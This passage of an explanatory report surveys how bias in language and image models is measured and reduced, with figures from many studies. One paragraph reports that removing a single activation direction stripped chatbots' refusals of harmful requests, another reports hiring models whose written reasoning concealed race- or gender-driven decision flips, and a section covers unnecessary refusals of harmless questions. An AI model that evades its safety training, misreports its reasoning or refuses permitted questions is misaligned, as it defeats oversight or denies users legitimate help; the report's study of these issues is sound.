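| Balanced | 29.9 points | 33.7 points | 20.5 points |

On FairFace, 38.8 points means the model picked one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65%. Balancing removed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the bias, depending on the pictures. It did not make the model worse at other tasks, and accuracy on a standard image test rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that developers should balance their data from the start but also need other methods.

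### Whether more data helps

Developers have mostly made their datasets larger rather than more balanced. A larger dataset contains more examples of every group, which should help groups with few. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this, though for languages rather than skin tones. The study trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. Between the 1 billion and 100 billion datasets, its largest model's error rate in matching images with text fell from 81% to 63% for Filipino but only from 53% to 50% for English, which reduced the gap between the two languages by about half.

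A larger collection also contains more stereotypes, so association bias does not follow the same pattern. An audit of the captions in two public datasets found hateful content nearly 12% more often in the dataset with 2 billion examples than in the one with 400 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation, which employed one of the auditors as a fellow.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on these two datasets, using 597 standardised portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. For each portrait, the model chose among "human being" and the seven animal and crime labels from OpenAI's audit of CLIP. The table shows how often three versions of CLIP chose "criminal" for men. ViT-L-14 is the largest version.

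| Model and training examples | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 400 million | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| ViT-B-16, 2 billion | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| ViT-B-32, 400 million | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| ViT-B-32, 2 billion | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L-14, 400 million | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14, 2 billion | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

With more training data, the two smaller models used the label less often and the largest used it far more often. In ViT-B-32, one of the smaller models, the racial gap widened even though the overall rate fell. The label became much rarer for white men but only somewhat rarer for Black men, so the difference between them grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. In ViT-B-16, the other smaller model, the difference narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23 points.

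In the largest model, "criminal" rose by about 65 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by about as much, so the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. The change for white women was arguably worse, because the model chose "human being" for them 56 points less often and chose one of the two insults instead.

Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse their results. Few people would caption a portrait "human being" on the web, so a model may fail to assign that label for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The larger dataset also included looser matches between image and caption, and the models trained on it may have had different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. The experiment shows that a larger dataset offers no protection against racist labels, but it does not isolate the effect of size.

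Other models trained on web images had different faults. *DataComp* (2023) reports that its models almost never gave faces a non-human label, with a probability of at most 0.1% for any group, although the developers had blurred the faces in the training images. But on FairFace these models mistook 20.7% of Black men for women. The commercial classifiers in the Gender Shades audit instead misjudged darker-skinned women most.

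Larger datasets may also make a model's prejudices more like people's. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements people make about character from a face. CLIP models trained on more data made judgements whose structure was closer to that of human judgements, and they reproduced subtler biases.

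### Changing the text

The cleanest experiment on language models changed only the pronouns in the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia family of GPT-style models in 2023 and kept copies from many stages of training. The researchers could therefore repeat the last 7% of training, or the last 21% for one model, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs fell for models of every size, most clearly for the larger ones, with little loss of general language ability.

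Since the rest of the text stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change, but it is less clear what changed in the models. The replacement went in one direction, so the models finished their training on text with almost no "he" and may simply have become more likely to write "she" everywhere. The CLIP experiments make this plausible, because there too the last stage of training quickly changed the general preference for one gender but had much less effect on the links between gender and occupations.

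Most developers cannot repeat a model's original training, so they can only choose the data for fine-tuning. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested how much that choice matters. They fine-tuned seven versions of BERT and related models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some training sets contained the original reviews, others had the gendered words removed, and others included a male and a female version of every review. Using three different lists of gendered words, they trained 63 classifiers in total.

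Researchers measured bias by making all the gendered words in each test review male, then making them all female, and comparing the two versions' scores on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a statistically significant bias, with 41 scoring the male versions higher and 16 the female versions. The differences were tiny. For the smaller version of BERT, changing the gender moved a review's score by 0.0056 on average, which would hardly ever turn a positive review into a negative one.

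Removing the gendered words from the training reviews left that figure at 0.0060, and balancing them left it at 0.0055. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias came mainly from the models' original training, not from the reviews. This is probably right for the size of the shifts in individual reviews, but balancing often reduced the average lean towards one gender. In the smaller RoBERTa model, balancing reduced the average difference from 0.0020 in favour of the male versions to zero. Individual reviews still shifted in both directions, but the shifts cancelled out.

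Factors other than the training text also influence the original model. The larger and smaller versions of BERT learned from the same text, but changing the gender moved the larger version's scores by 0.0082, about 50% more than the smaller version's.

Models also show gender bias in sentences without stereotyped language. Belém, Seshadri and colleagues, in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), used word counts from training text to find sentences in which no word was strongly associated with either gender. A fair model should give "he" and "she" about equal probability in such a sentence. The 28 models they tested did so in only 9% to 41% of cases. A general preference for one pronoun, which the log-probability score for BERT subtracts, could explain part of this result. Even so, removing stereotyped sentences from the training text would probably not be enough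 to make the models neutral.

### Diverse test data and diverse training data

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is one of the most carefully made recent photo collections and is meant for testing. Sony AI released it in November 2025 with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people agreed to this use, were paid and can withdraw their photographs later. They also reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. Most large face datasets consist of photographs taken from the web without their subjects' permission.

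Detailed descriptions of the people in a dataset make it easier to find out why a model makes more errors for one group than another. Using FHIBE, Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced part of the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. Earlier experiments on gender classifiers had also linked errors to hair, but their results differed on how much it mattered.

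A collection of this size is large enough to reveal a gap in error rates but much too small to train a modern image model from scratch. A test needs enough people from each group to measure that group's error rate precisely, whatever the group's share of the population. Suppose the true error rate for a group is 10%. With 100 people, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. With 500 people, it is 1.3 points. Equal numbers are a sensible default for a test. The best training mixture is the one that makes the model work well for everyone, and Gwilliam and colleagues' results show that it may not have equal numbers from each group.

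Training and test data also have to stay separate. A model that has trained on the test photographs can do well by remembering them, so its score is a poor guide to how it will treat anyone else. When Matias and colleagues let photographs of the same people appear in both training and testing, their skin tone classifier was right about 90% of the time, but that same version was right only 36% of the time on people it had never seen. The licences of two other diverse collections, FACET and Casual Conversations v2, forbid training on them. This protects their value as tests, but a developer who uses them to find a gap needs other photographs to close it.

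## Debiasing methods for language models

Most debiasing methods work on an existing language model rather than retraining it from scratch on better data. They train the model further, edit its weights or activations, or add instructions to the prompt. Nearly all of them lower a bias score on some test, but researchers have often found the bias again with a different test.

### Further training

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives the example "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", which is copied with "she" in place of "he". If a text has 80 sentences about male doctors and 20 about female ones, adding a swapped copy of every sentence gives 100 of each kind. Augmentation leaves masculine and feminine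 words equally common, unlike the one-way replacement of pronouns in the Pythia experiment.

A program that swaps gendered words using a list makes mistakes. "Her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him", and "she gave birth" becomes false after a swap. In French, the articles and adjectives have to change too. Race is harder to swap than gender because writers often don't mention it and few racial words come in clear pairs like "he" and "she".

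Dropout, which needs no word list, sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training examples. In 2020, Webster and colleagues increased this share for BERT and ALBERT during extra training and found less gender bias afterwards. They suggest that the increased dropout keeps the model from learning unwanted links between words.

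### Removing the gender direction

Another approach edits the embeddings directly. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for models that give each word a single embedding. They used ten pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", to estimate the direction in which male and female words differ. They then removed that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, so "nurse" changed but "mother" did not. If *g* is the gender direction, with length 1, the new embedding of a word *w* is

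w′ = w − (w · g) g.

In two dimensions, let gender lie along the first axis, so that *g* = (1, 0), and let "captain" be (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with *g* is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). Suppose "he" is (0.7, 0.7) and "she" is (−0.7, 0.7). Before the subtraction, the dot product of "captain" with "he" was 0.98 and with "she" 0.14. Afterwards both are 0.56, so "captain" is equally close to the two pronouns.

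The table applies the same step to three more words, also with invented numbers.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| captain | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| pilot | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| nurse | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

No word leans towards "he" or "she" any more, but the second number still separates the first two jobs from the last two. Someone who knew that "nurse" used to lean female could guess that "receptionist" did too.

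Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that word embeddings still carry gender bias after debiasing. They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and a 2018 version of GloVe that concentrates gender in the last number of each embedding, which users can then drop. For each, they took the 500 words that had originally leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and sorted them into two clusters by similarity, without using gender labels. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

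| Test | Projection, before | Projection, after | Standard GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After both debiasing methods, men's names were still associated with career words, and women's names with family words, to a statistically significant degree. Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction leaves most words about as similar to each other as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could learn from such words to favour men, even without using pronouns.

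The test words make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for ordinary vocabulary. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding would separate clothing from sport, even if it contained no prejudice. The result for names, career and family is better evidence that stereotypes survived.

Two later methods adapt projection to models like BERT, whose embeddings depend on the whole sentence. SentenceDebias copies each sentence that contains a gendered word, swaps the gender in the copy, and removes the directions in which the embeddings of the originals and copies differ most. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to detect whether a sentence contains male words, female words or neither. It then removes the information the classifier used and repeats the process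 with a new classifier trained on the modified embeddings.

### Self-Debias

Self-Debias, which Schick and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts word probabilities as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with an added sentence that encourages biased text, such as one saying that the text discriminates against people because of their gender. If a word's probability is higher by *d* in the second run, the method multiplies its probability in the normal run by exp(−λ*d*), where λ sets the strength of the reduction.

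Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 0.6, "he" at 0.3 and other words at 0.1. Adding the prejudiced sentence raises "she" to 0.7 and lowers the rest. If λ is 5, the method multiplies the 0.6 by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, which gives 0.36. After rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1, "she" has 0.48 and "he" has 0.39. If λ is 20, "she" falls to 0.17 and "he" rises to 0.62, making "he" the more likely word. The right strength therefore depends on the sentence.

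### Five methods compared

Meade and colleagues applied all five methods to the same models and measured the results with several tests. The table shows the stereotype scores for gender, where 50 means no preference. It also shows what each method did to GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next token)).

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

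| Method | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.28 | 57.25 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 |
| Augmentation | 59.61 | 56.11 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.66 | 55.34 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 57.25 | 51.15 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.34 | 52.29 | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 52.29 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 |

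SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score, 56.05, but more than doubled its perplexity, so the score may have moved towards 50 partly because GPT-2's choices became more random. INLP gave BERT the lowest stereotype scores but also weakened its language modelling, reducing its language score on StereoSet from 84.2 to 80.6.

Many of the other changes are too small to mean much. On CrowS-Pairs, augmentation lowered BERT's score by 1.14 points, equivalent to three of the 262 gender pairs. Results for the same model also vary between tests. Extra dropout improved BERT's score on CrowS-Pairs, made it slightly worse on StereoSet, and raised its average effect size on SEAT, the embedding test, from 0.62 to 0.77. INLP lowered that effect size to 0.20, which is unsurprising because SEAT compares embeddings and INLP removes gender from them.

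Self-Debias was the most consistent method, lowering the stereotype scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion on both benchmarks. It raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6% and BERT's equivalent measure by 23%. Meade and colleagues describe its effect on language ability as minimal, which fits GPT-2 better than BERT. Self-Debias works only when a model is producing words, so it cannot help a classifier built on BERT's embeddings.

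Methods designed around gender were less reliable for race. INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.33 to 67.96, while augmentation and Self-Debias each lowered it to 56.70.

After fine-tuning, the debiased models did about as well as the originals on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. BERT's average score was 77.7 without debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 with it. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing had removed. If so, the model could also relearn the gender associations, but the researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned models were less biased.

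### Human feedback

Chatbot developers rely mostly on post-training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Training on human ratings works best on bias that a person can see in a single answer, such as a claim that women make poor leaders, which a rater can mark down. If a model makes the chief executive a man in 90 stories out of 100, no single story gives a rater reason to object, and raters who compare two answers at a time have little chance to notice the pattern.

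When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers reported that training on human feedback had slightly reduced toxic language but had not reduced bias on tests including CrowS-Pairs. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test also suggest that post-training reduces open prejudice more than hidden associations.

Developers can use post-training to reduce hidden biases if they measure them first. Such training may be why the newer models in Gao and colleagues' experiment did not prefer white names.

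### BBQ and instructions not to discriminate

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish et al., 2022), tests whether a model fills gaps in its information with stereotypes. Each question comes in two forms. In the ambiguous form, the model might be told that Daniel and Maria both applied to run a department, then asked who was bad at making decisions. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other form adds a sentence that shows who it was, and the model should then name that person whether or not the answer fits the stereotype.

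For the ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name someone − 1).

Suppose a model correctly answers "can't be determined" to 80 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and names the other person in 5. The second factor is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A score of 0 means the model leans neither way, and a negative score means it leans against the stereotype. A model that always answers "can't be determined" also scores 0, but it answers every question in the second form incorrectly.

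*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli et al., 2023) used the BBQ benchmark to test whether telling a model to avoid stereotypes in the prompt reduces its bias. The instruction began to help in models with about 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It usually helped more in larger models and in models with more training on human feedback. This makes sense because a model must be able to understand an instruction and tend to follow it for the instruction to work.

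Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tried similar instructions on decisions such as hiring and lending. They used a language model to write paragraph-long scenarios and varied the race and gender of the person in each. In one instruction, they told the model that it was "really important" that demographic characteristics did not influence the decision. Simple instructions like this greatly reduced the differences between groups.

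The scenarios were short and contained little besides the decision, so the result may not hold everywhere. If it did, an employer could prevent discrimination by adding one sentence to a prompt.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias stopped working when the prompt more closely resembled one from a real company. They used Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and real CVs from the information technology sector, changing only the details that indicated an applicant's race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

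With plain prompts, the researchers confirmed the earlier results. The four open models they tested, three versions of Google's Gemma and one from Mistral, had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in how often they recommended an interview. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, the Mistral model's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

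All of these gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that passed a fairness test will stay fair after someone edits another part of it.

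Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or gender changed. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender and gave ordinary professional grounds for both decisions, so a manager who read only one explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Removing the names would not have been enough to make the models treat applicants equally. The researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous CVs, from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The open models favoured applicants from the Black universities. A university also signals prestige and location, so this result alone does not prove that the models were reacting to race.

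The study is a limited guide to current hiring software because its prompts usually lacked the detailed job description a real employer would include, and the models it tested are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026 and found no significant racial gap in hiring in any of them. The more lasting lesson for testing is that a result from a bare prompt may not hold with the prompt an employer actually uses.

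### Editing internal activations

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection but acts while the model is running. They recorded average activations for texts about Black and white people, used the difference to find a race direction, and did the same for gender. Then they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. If *u* is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint, an activation *v* becomes

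v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and race is represented along the first. If the first coordinate averages 0.6 for white applicants and −0.2 for Black applicants, *b* is the midpoint, 0.2. Activations of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.8) both become (0.2, 0.8), so the rest of the model receives the same input for two applicants who differed only along this axis.

Setting the first number to 0 would also have made them equal. In early trials, that simpler edit worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint lies between values the model normally produces, which may be why moving activations there does less harm.

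The researchers made the edit at every layer and for every token, which reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all. They had found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs, when company details were included, and when the university was the only clue to race. This last result supports the view that the models had inferred race from the university. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks cite another 2025 study in which a similar method removed only about half of the racial bias and transferred poorly to new prompts.

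The cost varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss is negligible for the first two models and substantial for the last.

Gonen and Goldberg's criticism of projection applies only partly here. They showed that a program could still recover a word's gender after the edit. Karvonen and Marks tested whether race and gender still changed a decision, and found that they mostly did not. They did not try to erase every association, and they note that an edited model might still link "nurse" with caregiving. Their results support using the edit for yes-or-no hiring decisions, but give no evidence that it would change the stories or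 reference letters a model writes.

The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company running an open model can make it, but a customer using GPT-4o over the internet cannot.

### Over-correction

Debiasing over-corrects when it replaces a bias against one group with a bias against another. In an extreme case from Meade and colleagues' survey, SentenceDebias changed GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.86 to 35.24, or from 12.9 points above the neutral score of 50 to 14.8 points below it. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 105 religious pairs, but someone who checked only whether the score had fallen would have counted this as the greatest success in the survey.

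Instructions can also reverse a model's bias. In one of Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, the largest model decided whether to admit students to a law course. With no instruction, it slightly favoured white students. When instructed not to discriminate and to reason before deciding, it favoured Black students.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's description of its culture, which praises diversity, caused the preferences in their study, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted that praise. Instructions alone cannot explain such preferences either, because Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 already favoured women and people who were not white before they added any instructions. Post-training is a plausible cause, since developers have worked to remove prejudice against these groups, but neither study isolated its effect.

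US law generally forbids hiring by race, whichever race benefits, and an employer who has told a model to ignore race would not expect its output to favor any race. Some people would defend a preference for Black applicants as compensation for the discrimination that Bertrand and Mullainathan measured among human employers, but an employer should make that choice openly and within the law.

A sound test has to measure the gap between groups in both directions, and a good method needs a target at which to stop correcting. Editing activations to the midpoint between the two groups provides that target because it treats both alike. An instruction to be careful about discrimination doesn't specify how large the correction should be.

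### Bias tests in the 2026 system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes a test in which a user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale". OpenAI uses GPT-4o to judge whether the answers to men and women differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype. The test uses more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an earlier model. Because these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

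| Model | Estimated rate of harmful differences |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.12% |

The differences between GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are within the margin of error, so there was no clear progress over these versions. On the difficult prompts, the rate for GPT-5.5 was about 11%. The estimate for normal use depends on dividing by ten, which is only a rough adjustment. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with people's, but a language model used as a judge could miss stereotypes it shares. The test compares only men's and women's names, so it does not measure racial bias.

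OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6 in July. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaced the section on bias with one on alignment, and its sections on model safety, robustness, health and factual errors contain no test of gender or racial bias. The change makes it harder to compare GPT-6 Astra's bias with that of its predecessors, but it does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is more biased.

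Anthropic still includes BBQ in its system cards, along with tests of political even-handedness and election integrity. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that both models perform similarly to earlier ones on bias and integrity, and very rarely refuse harmless requests in this area. In such documents, "bias" often means political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls political even-handedness "the lens" through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. A politically even-handed model could still stereotype by gender, for example by describing women as warm and men as ambitious.

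### Refusing to answer

A chatbot that refuses to say whether men make better leaders avoids repeating a stereotype. It can still praise men and women differently in reference letters, because a request for a letter doesn't prompt a refusal.

Research on refusals suggests that training a model to refuse requests does not remove the associations it has learned. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped chatbots from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations. The models could then give the answers they had been trained to withhold, and otherwise worked much as before. The research did not cover stereotypes, but they probably survive refusal training in the same way.

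Refusing also makes a model less useful when a question has a good answer. If the text states that Daniel made the bad decision, BBQ rightly counts a model as wrong for not naming him. A chatbot that refuses to discuss whether the US military draft applies to women withholds a plain fact about the law. Developers therefore have to measure unnecessary refusals along with bias, because a model that refuses too often could otherwise look fair.

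*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a bias test that gives chatbots no credit for avoiding a few well-known questions. A program writes questions, and a language model judges the answers, looking for bias that the user did not ask for and that is irrelevant to the question. Refusals are ignored. The program then writes variations on the questions that revealed the most bias and explores new subjects. It can also replace words like "woman" with a first name, as in ordinary conversation. If a chatbot refuses one question, the program moves on to others that the chatbot will answer, including questions about who looks after the children.

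## Debiasing methods for image models

An error gap between two groups can close because errors fall for the worse-off group or rise for the better-off group. After Microsoft retrained its gender classifier on more varied photographs, the gap narrowed because errors fell for the worse-off group. Many other methods change the training procedure, the network or the rule for reporting a match. Some of them narrowed the gap without helping the worse-off group.

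### Changing how much each group counts

Resampling shows the model pictures of a smaller group more often, and reweighting multiplies the errors on those pictures by a larger number. If a training set has 900 photographs from group A and 100 from group B, either method can make each photograph from B count nine times. Training then minimises

0.5 × error on A + 0.5 × error on B,

where ordinary training would use 0.9 and 0.1. A balanced training set has the same effect on the average, but resampling adds no new faces. The model sees the same 100 photographs again and again, and may memorise them.

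Group-robust training concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst. It looks for the model θ that achieves

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss (the penalty for wrong answers) on group *g*. Suppose an adjustment changes the losses from 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B to 0.4 and 0.5. Ordinary training would reject it, because the average over all 1,000 photographs rises from 0.24 to 0.41. Group-robust training would accept it, because the higher of the two losses falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

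In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group-robust training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier labelled people's hair as blond or dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. With ordinary training, accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Group-robust training by itself also gave 41.1% on the worst group, because the network had already fitted nearly every training photograph and no group had much loss left to reduce.

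When the researchers stopped training early, before the network could memorise its examples, accuracy on the worst group rose to 88.3% and overall accuracy fell to 91.8%. Stopping ordinary training early gave only 25.0% on the worst group, so the improvement needed both the method and early stopping. Some of the gain may come from the classifier labelling men "blond" more readily, which would cause more mistakes on dark-haired men. The method requires each person's group label during training but not afterwards.

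### Hiding the group or giving it its own output

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the model's embeddings. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the group from the embedding, and the main network is rewarded when the guess is wrong:

total loss = loss on the task − λ × adversary's loss,

where λ sets how much hiding the group matters. The difficulty is that useful information can also reveal the group. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, give the example of a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. The job suggests that the applicant is a woman, but a bank needs to know about it to assess the loan.

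Domain-independent training uses each person's group label explicitly. All groups share most of the network, but each has its own output layer, trained only on that group's pictures. The layer for women is trained only on pictures of women, so treating being a woman as evidence for "nurse" would not improve its predictions.

For a new picture, the system adds each label's scores from the layer for men and the layer for women, so it does not need the person's gender as an input. Suppose the layer for men gives "programmer" 3 points and "nurse" 1, and the layer for women gives them 1 and 2. The totals are 4 for "programmer" and 3 for "nurse", so the system chooses "programmer".

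Wang and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. The first used 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object, with colour standing in for gender. Five kinds appeared in colour 95% of the time, and the other five in greyscale 95% of the time. A standard network trained on this mixture classified 89.0% of colour pictures correctly. The same network trained only on greyscale pictures classified 93.0% of colour pictures correctly, although its training data contained none. The misleading link between colour and object lowered accuracy more than the extra information in the colours raised it.

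The second task was to recognise 34 attributes, such as smiling, in CelebA photographs. The score was average precision, weighted so that men and women with each attribute counted equally.

| Method | Objects, accuracy | Faces, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Resampling | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Domain-independent | 92.0% | 76.3% |

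Adversarial training did worse than no debiasing on both tasks. On the object task, it also failed to remove all the colour information. After one version of the training, a simple classifier could still distinguish colour from greyscale 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%.

Domain-independent training did best on the objects, raising accuracy on greyscale pictures, the harder half, from 88.0% to 91.7%. Resampling did best on the faces. Wang and colleagues explain that resampling works well when the groups look alike and examples are plentiful. When they replaced the greyscale pictures with ones from a different collection, resampling did slightly worse than standard training (78.6% against 79.4%). The score for faces combines men and women, so it can't show whether accuracy improved for the worse-off gender.

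### Levelling down

A debiasing method can close the gap in error rates between two groups by making a classifier less accurate for one group without making it more accurate for the other. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down. For example, if a classifier is wrong about 2% of group A and 10% of group B, a method that raises A's error rate to 10% closes the gap, but 80 more of every 1,000 people in A get a wrong answer and the error rate for B stays the same.

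Many fairness measures would rate a model as perfectly fair if its error rates for two groups were 10% and 10%. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests vision-language models on face matching, describes such measures, which use the largest difference between groups, the largest ratio or the Gini coefficient.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that this happens in practice. They compared debiasing methods on 13 CelebA attributes, such as glasses and grey hair, with men and women as the groups. One common measure looks only at people who have the attribute and compares the share that the classifier finds in each group:

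gap = |P(found | has attribute, group A) − P(found | has attribute, group B)|.

The table shows this gap and two results for the worse-off gender, before and after debiasing. The starting values differ because the methods used different networks. FairMixup trains on blends of pictures from the two groups. Adaptive g-SMOTE, the researchers' own method, uses an image generator to create new training pictures for the group with the lowest accuracy.

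| Method | Gap, points | Share found, worse-off gender | Accuracy, worse-off gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 | 57.1% → 59.7% | 89.5% → 89.1% |
| Domain-independent | 15.2 → 9.6 | 57.1% → 66.1% | 89.5% → 88.9% |
| Adversarial | 15.2 → 18.9 | 57.1% → 40.7% | 89.5% → 88.1% |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | 72.9% → 44.3% | 91.4% → 86.4% |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 12.5 → 14.3 | 61.3% → 59.8% | 90.1% → 90.4% |

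FairMixup is the clearest case of levelling down. It more than halved the gap, but the classifier then missed most of the people with the attribute in both groups. Reweighting and domain-independent training are less clear cases because they slightly lowered accuracy for the worse-off gender but found more of its members who had the attribute. That could be better if a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy as the measure because a classifier can find more people just by predicting "yes" more often.

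Their own method raised accuracy for the worse-off gender by only 0.2 points and widened the gap between the genders. It did much better in a harder test with four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person had the attribute. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

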